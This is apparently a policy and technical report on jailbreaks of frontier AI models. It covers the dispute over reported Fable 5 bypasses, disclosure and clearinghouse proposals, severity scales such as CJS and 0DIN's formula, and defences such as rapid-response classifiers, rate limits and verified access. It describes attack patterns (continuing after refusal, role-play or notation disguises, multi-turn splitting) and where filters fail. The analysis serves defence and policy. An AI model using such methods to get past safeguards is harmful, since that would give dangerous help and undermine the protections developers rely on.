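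Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It mainly argued that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after a refusal, a weakness that nearly all language models share. Doing so does not switch off the classifiers. After examining the examples, Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

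The two sides partly disagreed about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for a technique that defeats the core safeguards and gives real help with something like a biological weapon. In the ordinary sense, getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak, even if the answer is useless. By 30 June Anthropic was itself calling the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, which is easier to defend than saying there had been none.

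Anthropic had the better evidence about the danger. It could presumably compare the screenshots with its stored conversations, and flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which may explain why another model had written some of the answers. But its wider review is weaker support than it sounds, because the tools it uses to find misuse in the records may miss the same things the classifiers miss. Readers could not check either account. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's widely read blog, Schneier on Security, stated without qualification that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

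### Complaints about the reporting channels

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave argue that researchers who want to report a jailbreak responsibly often have no good way to do it. Both have themselves found universal jailbreaks in leading models.

They complain first that many developers offer no suitable channel. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This is a single report, and xAI may have acted on it without answering, but a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish or whether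 to try again.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, though not chemical or nuclear weapons. The essay's claim that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak directly therefore seems too strong in Anthropic's case. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in practice they have had to approach people they knew inside the companies to get attention.

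They object just as strongly to the confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to tell a second developer that the same technique works on its model. A person who refuses to sign may post the jailbreak on X instead. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

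The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that has boasted that its model held up in testing has a reason to call a finding minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. According to the essay, these companies listen to FAR.AI but still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

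Fear of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to acknowledge reports of jailbreaks. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a written record of a known danger could later help somebody prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible reason for companies' silence, but they have no direct evidence that any developer has ignored a jailbreak for this reason. An overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

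Anthropic once wrote that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate and well-paid ways to report it, but its own cyber programme does not pay for reports.

### Google's reason for leaving jailbreaks out

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It therefore prefers users to report bad answers from within the product.

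This objection has some merit, because a bounty suits a flaw that an engineer can confirm and fix, while a jailbreak may reflect a general weakness in how a model learned to refuse. Blocking one wording can leave dozens of others that still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's late-June classifier, trained in response to the Amazon report, also suggests that a developer can at least stop a particular technique quickly.

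Even if Google is right about repairs, it would benefit from knowing what to repair. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method that produced it or find out whether anyone had read the complaint. The legal form carried a warning that submitting it would not guarantee action. These tools may be adequate for collecting thousands of offensive answers, but not for reporting a technique that works on almost every question about weapons.

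### How long to keep a jailbreak secret

Nobody in this dispute proposes publishing a powerful jailbreak immediately. Until the developer blocks it, anyone who reads about it can use it, and the people most eager to do so may have the worst plans. The two sides disagree about how long the researcher should wait before publishing and whom the researcher may tell in the meantime.

In conventional cybersecurity, researchers usually gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing their findings. They could also share the findings privately with others the flaw affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could tell governments and other developers immediately.

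Keeping the exact prompts secret for longer makes sense, because a repair by one company may not protect anyone else. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been circulating since an earlier model. If a jailbreak works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, publishing it never becomes harmless. But the need to withhold the prompts hardly justifies forbidding a researcher to say that a company had a serious weakness and took three months to fix it.

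### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

A researcher who finds a technique that works on five companies' models currently has to follow each company's own reporting rules, if it has any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive the report, have specialists grade it, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a deadline for fixes, help the researcher publish afterwards, and pay a reward from a fund that the developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

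The model for reporting problems with AI systems is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

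The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the companies to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how quickly, if at all, news of a jailbreak passes from one member to the others.

A clearinghouse would be a target for criminals and intelligence agencies, because it would hold working jailbreaks for the most capable models. Its deadlines would be hard to set when one developer needed two days for a repair and another needed two months. It would also need a common way to decide which reports are urgent, and developers do not yet agree on one.

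## How the severity of a bypass is graded

Calling something a "jailbreak" does little to help a developer decide how quickly to act. The term covers both Pliny's screenshots, which Anthropic said contained only general, publicly available information, and the techniques AISI used to make GPT-5.6 Sol search for software flaws and write exploits on its own. A team that responded to both with the same urgency would either waste much of its time or eventually miss something dangerous.

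In the summer of 2026, responses to jailbreaks had no obvious relation to their severity. In June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after a report of a narrow jailbreak. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI expected further testing to find more universal jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks or respond to them. Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and it published an early draft in July.

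### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

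| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One software flaw (0 points) | Many kinds of attack |
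| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full points) |

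Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using AI models. A jailbreak that takes great skill with AI models to use, but produces work that would impress a professional hacker, would have a high capability gain and a low ease of weaponization. Another might work for anyone who pastes in a paragraph but produce only what a beginner's textbook contains.

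Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 possible flaws in a program, of which three are real. Only an expert could check the list and find those three, so the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

The grader then adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. In one of Anthropic's examples, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. In another, a harmless example of SQL injection (a common way to attack a website's database) from ordinary tutorials rates CJS-0.

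The initial level is a minimum. A grader may raise it if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.
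- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed weakness.

Because the rule only allows a calculated score to be raised, a company can't argue down an inconvenient one. It can still assign low points on each axis in the first place, and that choice matters most for capability gain.

### Why zero capability gain ends the scoring

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the grader stops there and classes it as CJS-0. Without this rule, a trick for getting a model to explain a textbook attack could earn points for being public, easy to use and applicable to many targets, and might reach a high level without giving attackers anything new.

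Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4J, which many programs use to keep logs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware, among many other things.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and has it find the Log4Shell vulnerability. The jailbreak is serious because the examples assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time. In a third example, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the severity level falls to CJS-0.

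Log4Shell itself still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws and the model for Anthropic's draft. CVSS grades the flaw, which still puts a server that nobody has updated since 2021 in great danger. The CJS scale instead grades what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, and in this case the jailbreak adds nothing.

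A capability gain can disappear much faster than this example suggests. Log4J's maintainers released a patch in December 2021, within weeks of the flaw's discovery. Once the flaw was public, an attacker could read about it and didn't need a jailbroken model to find it. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer may have to regrade a jailbreak that it hasn't fixed.

### Applying the draft to the Amazon finding

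This unofficial scoring of the Amazon report on Fable 5 relies on Anthropic's account of the facts. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software flaws. They also got it to write code that exploited those flaws, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the draft. Anthropic then found that it could reproduce the demonstrations with several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

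On those facts, the capability gain is zero. The grader stops, and the finding is CJS-0.

A grader who gave the jailbreak one point for capability gain would then have to score it on the other criteria. It might earn points for breadth because it worked on more than one flaw, though Anthropic says it unblocked only one borderline behaviour. It would score at or near zero for discoverability if Amazon kept the technique confidential. Ease of weaponization is hard to judge without knowing how much prompting the researchers needed. The total would probably still be low.

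The more important uncertainty is what the grader should compare. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Amazon demonstrated, but not what the same technique could have achieved on a harder target. Fable 5's classifiers exist partly to stop it from finding flaws that other models can't find, and if the technique also unblocked that ability, a score of zero would be much too low. A grader could find out by trying the technique on flaws that the other models are known to miss. Anthropic says the jailbreak unblocked only one behaviour, which suggests that it would have failed this test, but the company had a great deal at stake in the dispute.

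The timing is also some reason for caution, because Anthropic was already arguing that the Amazon finding was minor when it proposed a scale on which such a finding rates CJS-0. The Log4Shell examples give a good independent reason for the rule, but the Amazon case can't be used to test whether the scale works.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

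The Frontier Model Forum is more likely than Anthropic alone to get the industry to use a common scale, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also members. Its members already had separate frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Those frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak scale grades a particular failure of its safeguards.

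A common scale would also make the members' agreement to share information about jailbreaks more useful. They signed it in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. A company that receives a report from a competitor needs to know whether to deal with it immediately or next week. A rating of "high" is little help if the two companies define it differently.

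### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, grades jailbreaks differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1.

- BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects. 0DIN caps the count at six developers.
- BM is the share of tested models that it affects, with a cap of 15.
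- RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works.
- FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, as a percentage divided by 100.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. The four terms are 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4, which add up to a score of 6.95.

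0DIN measures quality with five standard tests. Two concern illegal drugs, one a nerve agent and one anthrax, and the fifth checks whether a model will reproduce the opening of a Harry Potter book. The drug and weapon tests check for particular technical details, so different graders should get similar results, but an answer could contain those details and still be useless in a laboratory. 0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it found that those three broke their own rules too easily.

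The formula has no term for capability gain. A jailbreak that extracts a page of Harry Potter can earn points for fidelity, although the attacker could get the same text from a library. And because 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models are affected, a jailbreak that works on only one model can't score very high, however capable that model is. Suppose a technique works perfectly on all five subjects but on only one of 15 models from six developers. Its score would be 2.5 × 1/6 + 1.5 × 1/15 + 3 + 3, or about 6.5. The technique in 0DIN's example scored higher, although its answers were worse and it failed on one subject in three.

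This weighting is reasonable for a bounty programme that deals with many companies, since a technique that works on everyone's models needs more people to fix it. It is less helpful to the developer of a single affected model, because that developer has a complete failure to deal with whether or not its competitors have the same problem.

The two scales also cover different subjects. Anthropic's draft applies only to cybersecurity, and none of 0DIN's five standard tests involves hacking, so those tests would not have captured the Amazon finding.

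### Lessons from software flaws

CVSS gave software companies, security teams and regulators a common way to describe how bad a flaw was. Many organisations then used the scores to decide what to fix first, which worked much less well. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected system is open to the internet, and how much the system matters to its owner. The newsletter cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

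For years, US federal agencies relied mainly on CVSS to set repair deadlines. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has since replaced it for this purpose with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method for deciding how to respond to a flaw based on its context. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 kinds of information and can reportedly reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

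The CJS draft has a similar gap, because its axes for ease of weaponization and discoverability give some idea of how often attackers might use a jailbreak but don't measure how often they have used it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), which criticises studies that treat a model's test results as direct evidence of danger, explains that risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and what the consequences will be.

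The developer of a hosted model could often find out whether anyone has already used a bypass. A company that makes ordinary software usually can't see who is attacking its customers' computers, but Anthropic can search recent conversations for a technique it has learned about. Finding ten accounts that had used a jailbreak to attack hospitals would be a better guide to urgency than estimating how easily somebody might discover the jailbreak. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the stored records are incomplete.

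The severity of a jailbreak also depends on how the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that a company could lose far more from the same jailbreak if its model can operate its main computer systems without supervision than if the model is a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic can't grade a jailbreak separately for every customer, so each customer would have to adjust the level for its own systems. The newsletter predicts that most won't, since most didn't adjust CVSS scores.

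These are mainly arguments against using a severity level by itself. Government officials and developers who disagree about a jailbreak can make progress if they first establish what they disagree about, such as its capability gain. In June they had no agreed terms for doing this.

### Whether the points can be added

The points on each axis rank jailbreaks. A jailbreak with four points for capability gain is more useful to an attacker than one with two, but nobody has measured whether it is twice as useful or ten times. It is therefore questionable to add points for capability gain to points for something different, such as how easy the technique is to find.

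Two jailbreaks can get the same initial level even when a developer might reasonably want to respond to them very differently. For example, one hypothetical jailbreak produces expert-level attacks on a single flaw. It scores four points for capability gain, none for breadth, one for ease of weaponization and none for discoverability. Another gives beginners a little help with many common attacks, and scores one, two, one and one on the same criteria. Both total five points.

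Adding would make sense if the axes represented factors that multiply. The expected harm from a jailbreak might be roughly the harm from one attack, times the number of kinds of attack it allows, times the number of people able to use it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(*a* × *b* × *c*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c*

The total would be a fair measure of overall severity if every point on every axis represented the same proportional increase in harm, such as a tripling. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests something like this. The zero rule would also fit, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. Zero has no logarithm, so a scale based on adding needs a separate rule for that case.

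The draft provides no measurements showing that a point for discoverability multiplies harm as much as a point for capability gain. Graders can correct some mistakes by raising the level, but they can't correct a total that is too high. Anthropic's first reason for raising the level covers the expert-level attack on a single flaw quite well. Overrating a jailbreak is probably safer than underrating it, although a developer that works for a week on an overrated one has less time for the others.

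Discoverability causes a more practical problem. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, which lowers the total without making the model safer. If somebody else finds the technique and posts it online, the score jumps. A developer that had used the lower level to justify a slow repair would then have no fix ready for a public jailbreak.

### A baseline that moves

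Capability gain depends on the baseline of what attackers can already do, which the draft leaves open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for the industry and said it might benefit from common practices.

One difficulty is deciding whether the capabilities counted as already available should include those of models that must first be jailbroken. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each. If everything a jailbroken Grok can do counts as available, the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity score of similar jailbreaks of other developers' models.

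Anthropic could reply that this is accurate, since repairing Fable 5 would protect few people if an attacker could get equally good help from another model for the price of a restaurant meal. But this reasoning would work badly as a general rule for the industry, because each developer could cite the others' failures as a reason to leave its own unrepaired, and the help would remain available from all of them.

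The baseline also includes the developer's own models. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, and Anthropic decides what Opus 4.8 may help with. The more freely a company lets its older models answer, the less capability a user gains by jailbreaking its newest one.

Open-weight models will raise the baseline. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. If the best open-weight models stayed that close, a jailbreak that was critical when a frontier model launched could, within a year, add little to what an attacker could already do with an open-weight model. By then the developer would probably have released a stronger model, and graders would have to assess that one from scratch.

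### Who does the grading

Anthropic's draft partly addresses the complaint by Barton-Cooper and Gleave that developers grade jailbreaks by criteria they don't publish. A researcher who disagrees with a grade can now say which axis was scored wrongly. But the developer still has most of the evidence. To measure capability gain properly, a grader has to run the jailbreak many times and compare the results with those of other models. Outsiders may lose access to the jailbroken model as soon as the developer blocks the technique or closes their account.

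The companies drafting the scale with Anthropic have their own interests. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 finding, also sells access to Claude. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as the scores some software companies give their own flaws. It would prefer an independent body to take over the work.

The newsletter's author favours moving the scale to OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security weaknesses. OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers jailbreaks along with problems such as corrupted training data and misbehaving AI agents. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so the move would reduce the developers' control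 over the scale without removing their influence.

An independent grader would need access to working jailbreaks and to the models they affect. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI already have some of this access. They could check developers' scores for the most serious cases and leave the thousands of minor reports to the developers.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

The axes would need changes before anyone could use them for biology. A person who gets working malicious code from a jailbroken model may be able to run it immediately, but a person who gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Anthropic's definition of ease of weaponization mainly covers effort and skill with AI models, so it would leave out most of these obstacles.

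The zero rule would fail badly for sexual images of real people. Many tools can already make such images, so a jailbreak that unblocked them in one more model might provide no capability gain and be rated informational. Yet every new picture harms the person it shows, even if another program could have made it. For this kind of misuse, the number of people harmed would measure severity far better than the attacker's advantage over existing tools.

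## Fixes that leave the model available

A severity level helps a developer decide how quickly to act. For the worst jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Most bypasses are much less serious, and the developer can deal with them while customers keep using the model. The fixes range from closing one account to retraining the model.

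### Banning accounts

Banning an account affects the fewest people and takes effect almost immediately. The developer needs only enough evidence that someone has used it to break the rules.

However, banning a user doesn't stop their jailbreak from working. The former Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed said that trained users switched accounts when a company blocked one. The jailbreak will also work for anyone else who has it.

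Bans are most useful against people who are still developing a jailbreak, because their failed attempts trigger warnings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 over several months in 2025. OpenAI switched off its automatic bans for these testers. By the end, they could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated techniques, and they triggered many warnings in the process. AISI concluded that OpenAI's monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried the same thing, which would eventually lead to a ban. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak triggers fewer warnings and is more likely to keep their account.

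Account bans burden people whom the developer bans by mistake. If a thief used a stolen password, the ban also locks out the account's owner, who may be in the middle of urgent work.

### Turning a few examples into a filter

The developer can stop the technique itself by adding a rule that blocks text matching a certain pattern, or by retraining a classifier to recognise the attack. Either change affects everyone whose requests resemble the attack, including people who make them for innocent reasons.

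Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how few examples such a repair needs. People had publicly broken even some of the best defences of the time within hours of their release. The researchers therefore proposed that developers concentrate on spotting new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class quickly. Their best method worked as follows:

1. Collect at least one successful example of the technique.
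2. Have a language model summarise how the example works, then write a new prompt that applies the same approach to a different harmful request. Repeat this until there are about 1,000 variants of each technique.
3. Combine the variants with harmless conversations, and train a classifier that reads prompts to tell the two apart.
4. Adjust the classifier's threshold so that it refuses no more requests overall than it did before.

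The team tried this on six techniques and three models, including GPT-4o. Given one example of each technique, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For variants kept out of training, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15.

Much of this improvement came from the generated variants. When the team trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the training included the full set of variants. Simple pattern-matching rules also worked well against the original techniques, but they lost more of their effectiveness when the attack changed.

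The experiment assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. In practice, recognising one may take much longer than the retraining, because a successful jailbreak often sets off no alert.

### Retraining in less than a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in commercial use. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a small classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of other companies' models. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated the classifier mainly with an automated system.

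Staff first confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful content has got through and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Several language models then spend about five hours producing some 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Checking the samples and selecting those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones, takes another three hours. Training takes six hours, bringing the total to about 16 hours. Two of the six updates the researchers studied in detail needed a further round of training and took about 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each new threat.

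The harmless samples are as important as the harmful ones. If every training example in classical Chinese were an attack, the classifier might learn to block all classical Chinese, including a literature student's harmless requests. The system therefore rewrites harmless requests in the same style. For a new subject, such as gambling, it uses pairs of requests, one for help with gambling and one for help discouraging it.

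The results for two of the threats show why this pairing is useful.

| Threat | Harmful requests caught: original → updated | Harmless requests blocked: original → updated |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Harmful requests disguised as role-play | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

The original classifier caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but it also blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. A developer that measured only the attacks would have seen almost no reason to update it.

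In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack written in a language with little training text, because the models that generate the samples were weak in that language too. Sangfor then handed the problem to its staff. The system also handles only one request or exchange at a time, so it offers little protection against someone who spreads a task over a long conversation.

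Some designs try to do without human confirmation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for unfamiliar attacks and trains on them, usually in only two training steps. When Ming and colleagues tested it, the classifier never detected two kinds of misinformation that looked like ordinary text, so it never learned to block them. Sangfor keeps its human check partly because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the system's training with misleading examples.

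### Why related techniques still work

A classifier learns whatever its harmful examples have in common, which may be their wording or format rather than the method behind them. A developer may therefore block the published version of a jailbreak but miss a new version of the same idea. When Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's test, they assumed that developers had already blocked widely shared prompts, so they adapted the ideas behind those prompts and wrote most of the versions themselves.

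Fixing one weakness may do little for another, as Sangfor's updates to its classifier show. Ming and colleagues scored each version from 0 to 100, counting both missed threats and wrongful blocks. The original scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. The first five updates, aimed at other threats, raised this only to 69, and the sixth, aimed at the notation, raised it to 97.

A developer that tests a fix only with the reported prompt can learn only whether that prompt still works. It also needs to test variants that it did not use in training. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and that it planned to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after launch.

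An incomplete fix can still be worthwhile if the methods left to attackers make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two elaborate disguises that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other, so an attacker using either would get much worse help. This benefit disappears if somebody finds a method that leaves the model's abilities intact, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

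### Checking a fix for new false positives

A hurried fix can easily block too many harmless requests. Developers can reduce this risk by using harmless conversations to set the new classifier's threshold, as Anthropic did with WildChat for its first classifiers. Peng and colleagues also used WildChat, but acknowledged that they had trained their classifier on conversations from it, which probably made its refusal rate look lower than it would be on other conversations.

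Anthropic also runs a silent trial, in which the new classifier scores real customers' requests without blocking any, so the company can see how often the classifier would have intervened. Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 0.05% this way. If a repair raised that rate to 0.06% on a service with 100 million requests a day, it would block another 10,000 requests daily.

An overall rate can also hide a problem for one group, such as the programmers whose work Anthropic's late-June classifier interrupted. A repair can weaken protection against older attacks. Sangfor normally releases an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

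### Fable 5's biology safeguards

When a developer has no precise classifier yet, it can send a whole class of requests to a weaker model and narrow the restriction later. Anthropic did this with biology requests to Fable 5 because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. It revised the restriction in August, 59 days after launch. The model was offline for 19 of those days.

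Biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones because researchers often have to work with the thing they want to defend against. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research.

The new rules let Fable 5 answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. Anthropic acknowledges that the remaining blocks, which also cover molecular design, leave Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The revision therefore did little for scientists in these fields, who could make the most of the model's abilities.

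Retraining the classifier again would not fully solve the scientists' problem, because their legitimate requests can be identical to dangerous ones. Anthropic has turned to checking who is asking. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it announced an access programme for biology that it had developed with the US government.

### Limiting rates

A developer can also cap how many requests an account may send in an hour or a day. The cap needs no new classifier, takes effect quickly and works even when nobody understands the bypass. It is most useful against attackers who need to send many requests, such as those behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

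Rate limits also slow the search for a jailbreak. At the lowest success rate in Gray Swan's November contest, an attacker would need about 230 messages for a 50% chance of success, if each attempt were independent. With a limit of 50 messages a day, sending them would take almost five days. Somebody with ten accounts could still send them in half a day, and a person with a reliable jailbreak may need only a few messages.

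A general limit mostly burdens customers who run large automated jobs. A developer could spare many of them by limiting only requests that a classifier flags. A hospital programmer who triggered two false alarms would not notice the limit, while someone who triggered two hundred would have to wait.

### Verified access for security professionals

Restrictions on security work are easier to justify if defenders can get exemptions. OpenAI launched a programme for this in February, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused less security work and could examine compiled programs without their source code. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's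 set of security products, and has two levels, which OpenAI described as follows at the end of November 2026.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, checking repairs | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled research on software flaws |
| Who can apply | Adults, organisations and governments | Businesses and other organisations, but not individuals |
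| Models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Those models, plus newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised security models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Approved customers keep the standard safeguards until an administrator turns on the extra access. In OpenAI's Codex app, users also have to switch it on for a request.

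Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires more evidence at its higher tiers. To get Red Team Access, a security-testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a redacted report or other proof of recent work. These checks are reasonable, but they favour established companies. Even a talented independent researcher cannot get beyond the lowest tier. Reviews for Red Team Access have also exceeded the two-week target because of high demand.

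Verification also creates accounts that are unusually valuable to criminals. A thief could use one through a stolen API key, the code that lets a program connect to the model without a person logging in. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace these keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them for that tier on 15 December 2026. Until then, a thief could use a stolen key for up to a week, which may be long enough to break into a company.

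Approved users may also abuse their access. A professional tester could attack a company without its permission, and the requests might look exactly like those from a legitimate job. Anthropic therefore requires participants to let it keep their conversations, although it exempts some organisations. OpenAI may limit access for customers who store no records or who connect through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

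Someone approved for access might sell or share it. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for others. Anthropic lets separately approved security firms use Claude for clients if the clients receive only finished work and never prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic also considers whether somebody could compel an applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a greater risk that they will pass on the capabilities or use them for another purpose. This probably excludes some people whose work is lawful.

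### Retraining the model

Retraining the model can make it less dependent on the classifiers around it, but it changes the product for everyone. Retraining also requires new training data and another round of safety tests, and customers may need to check that their software still works with the new version.

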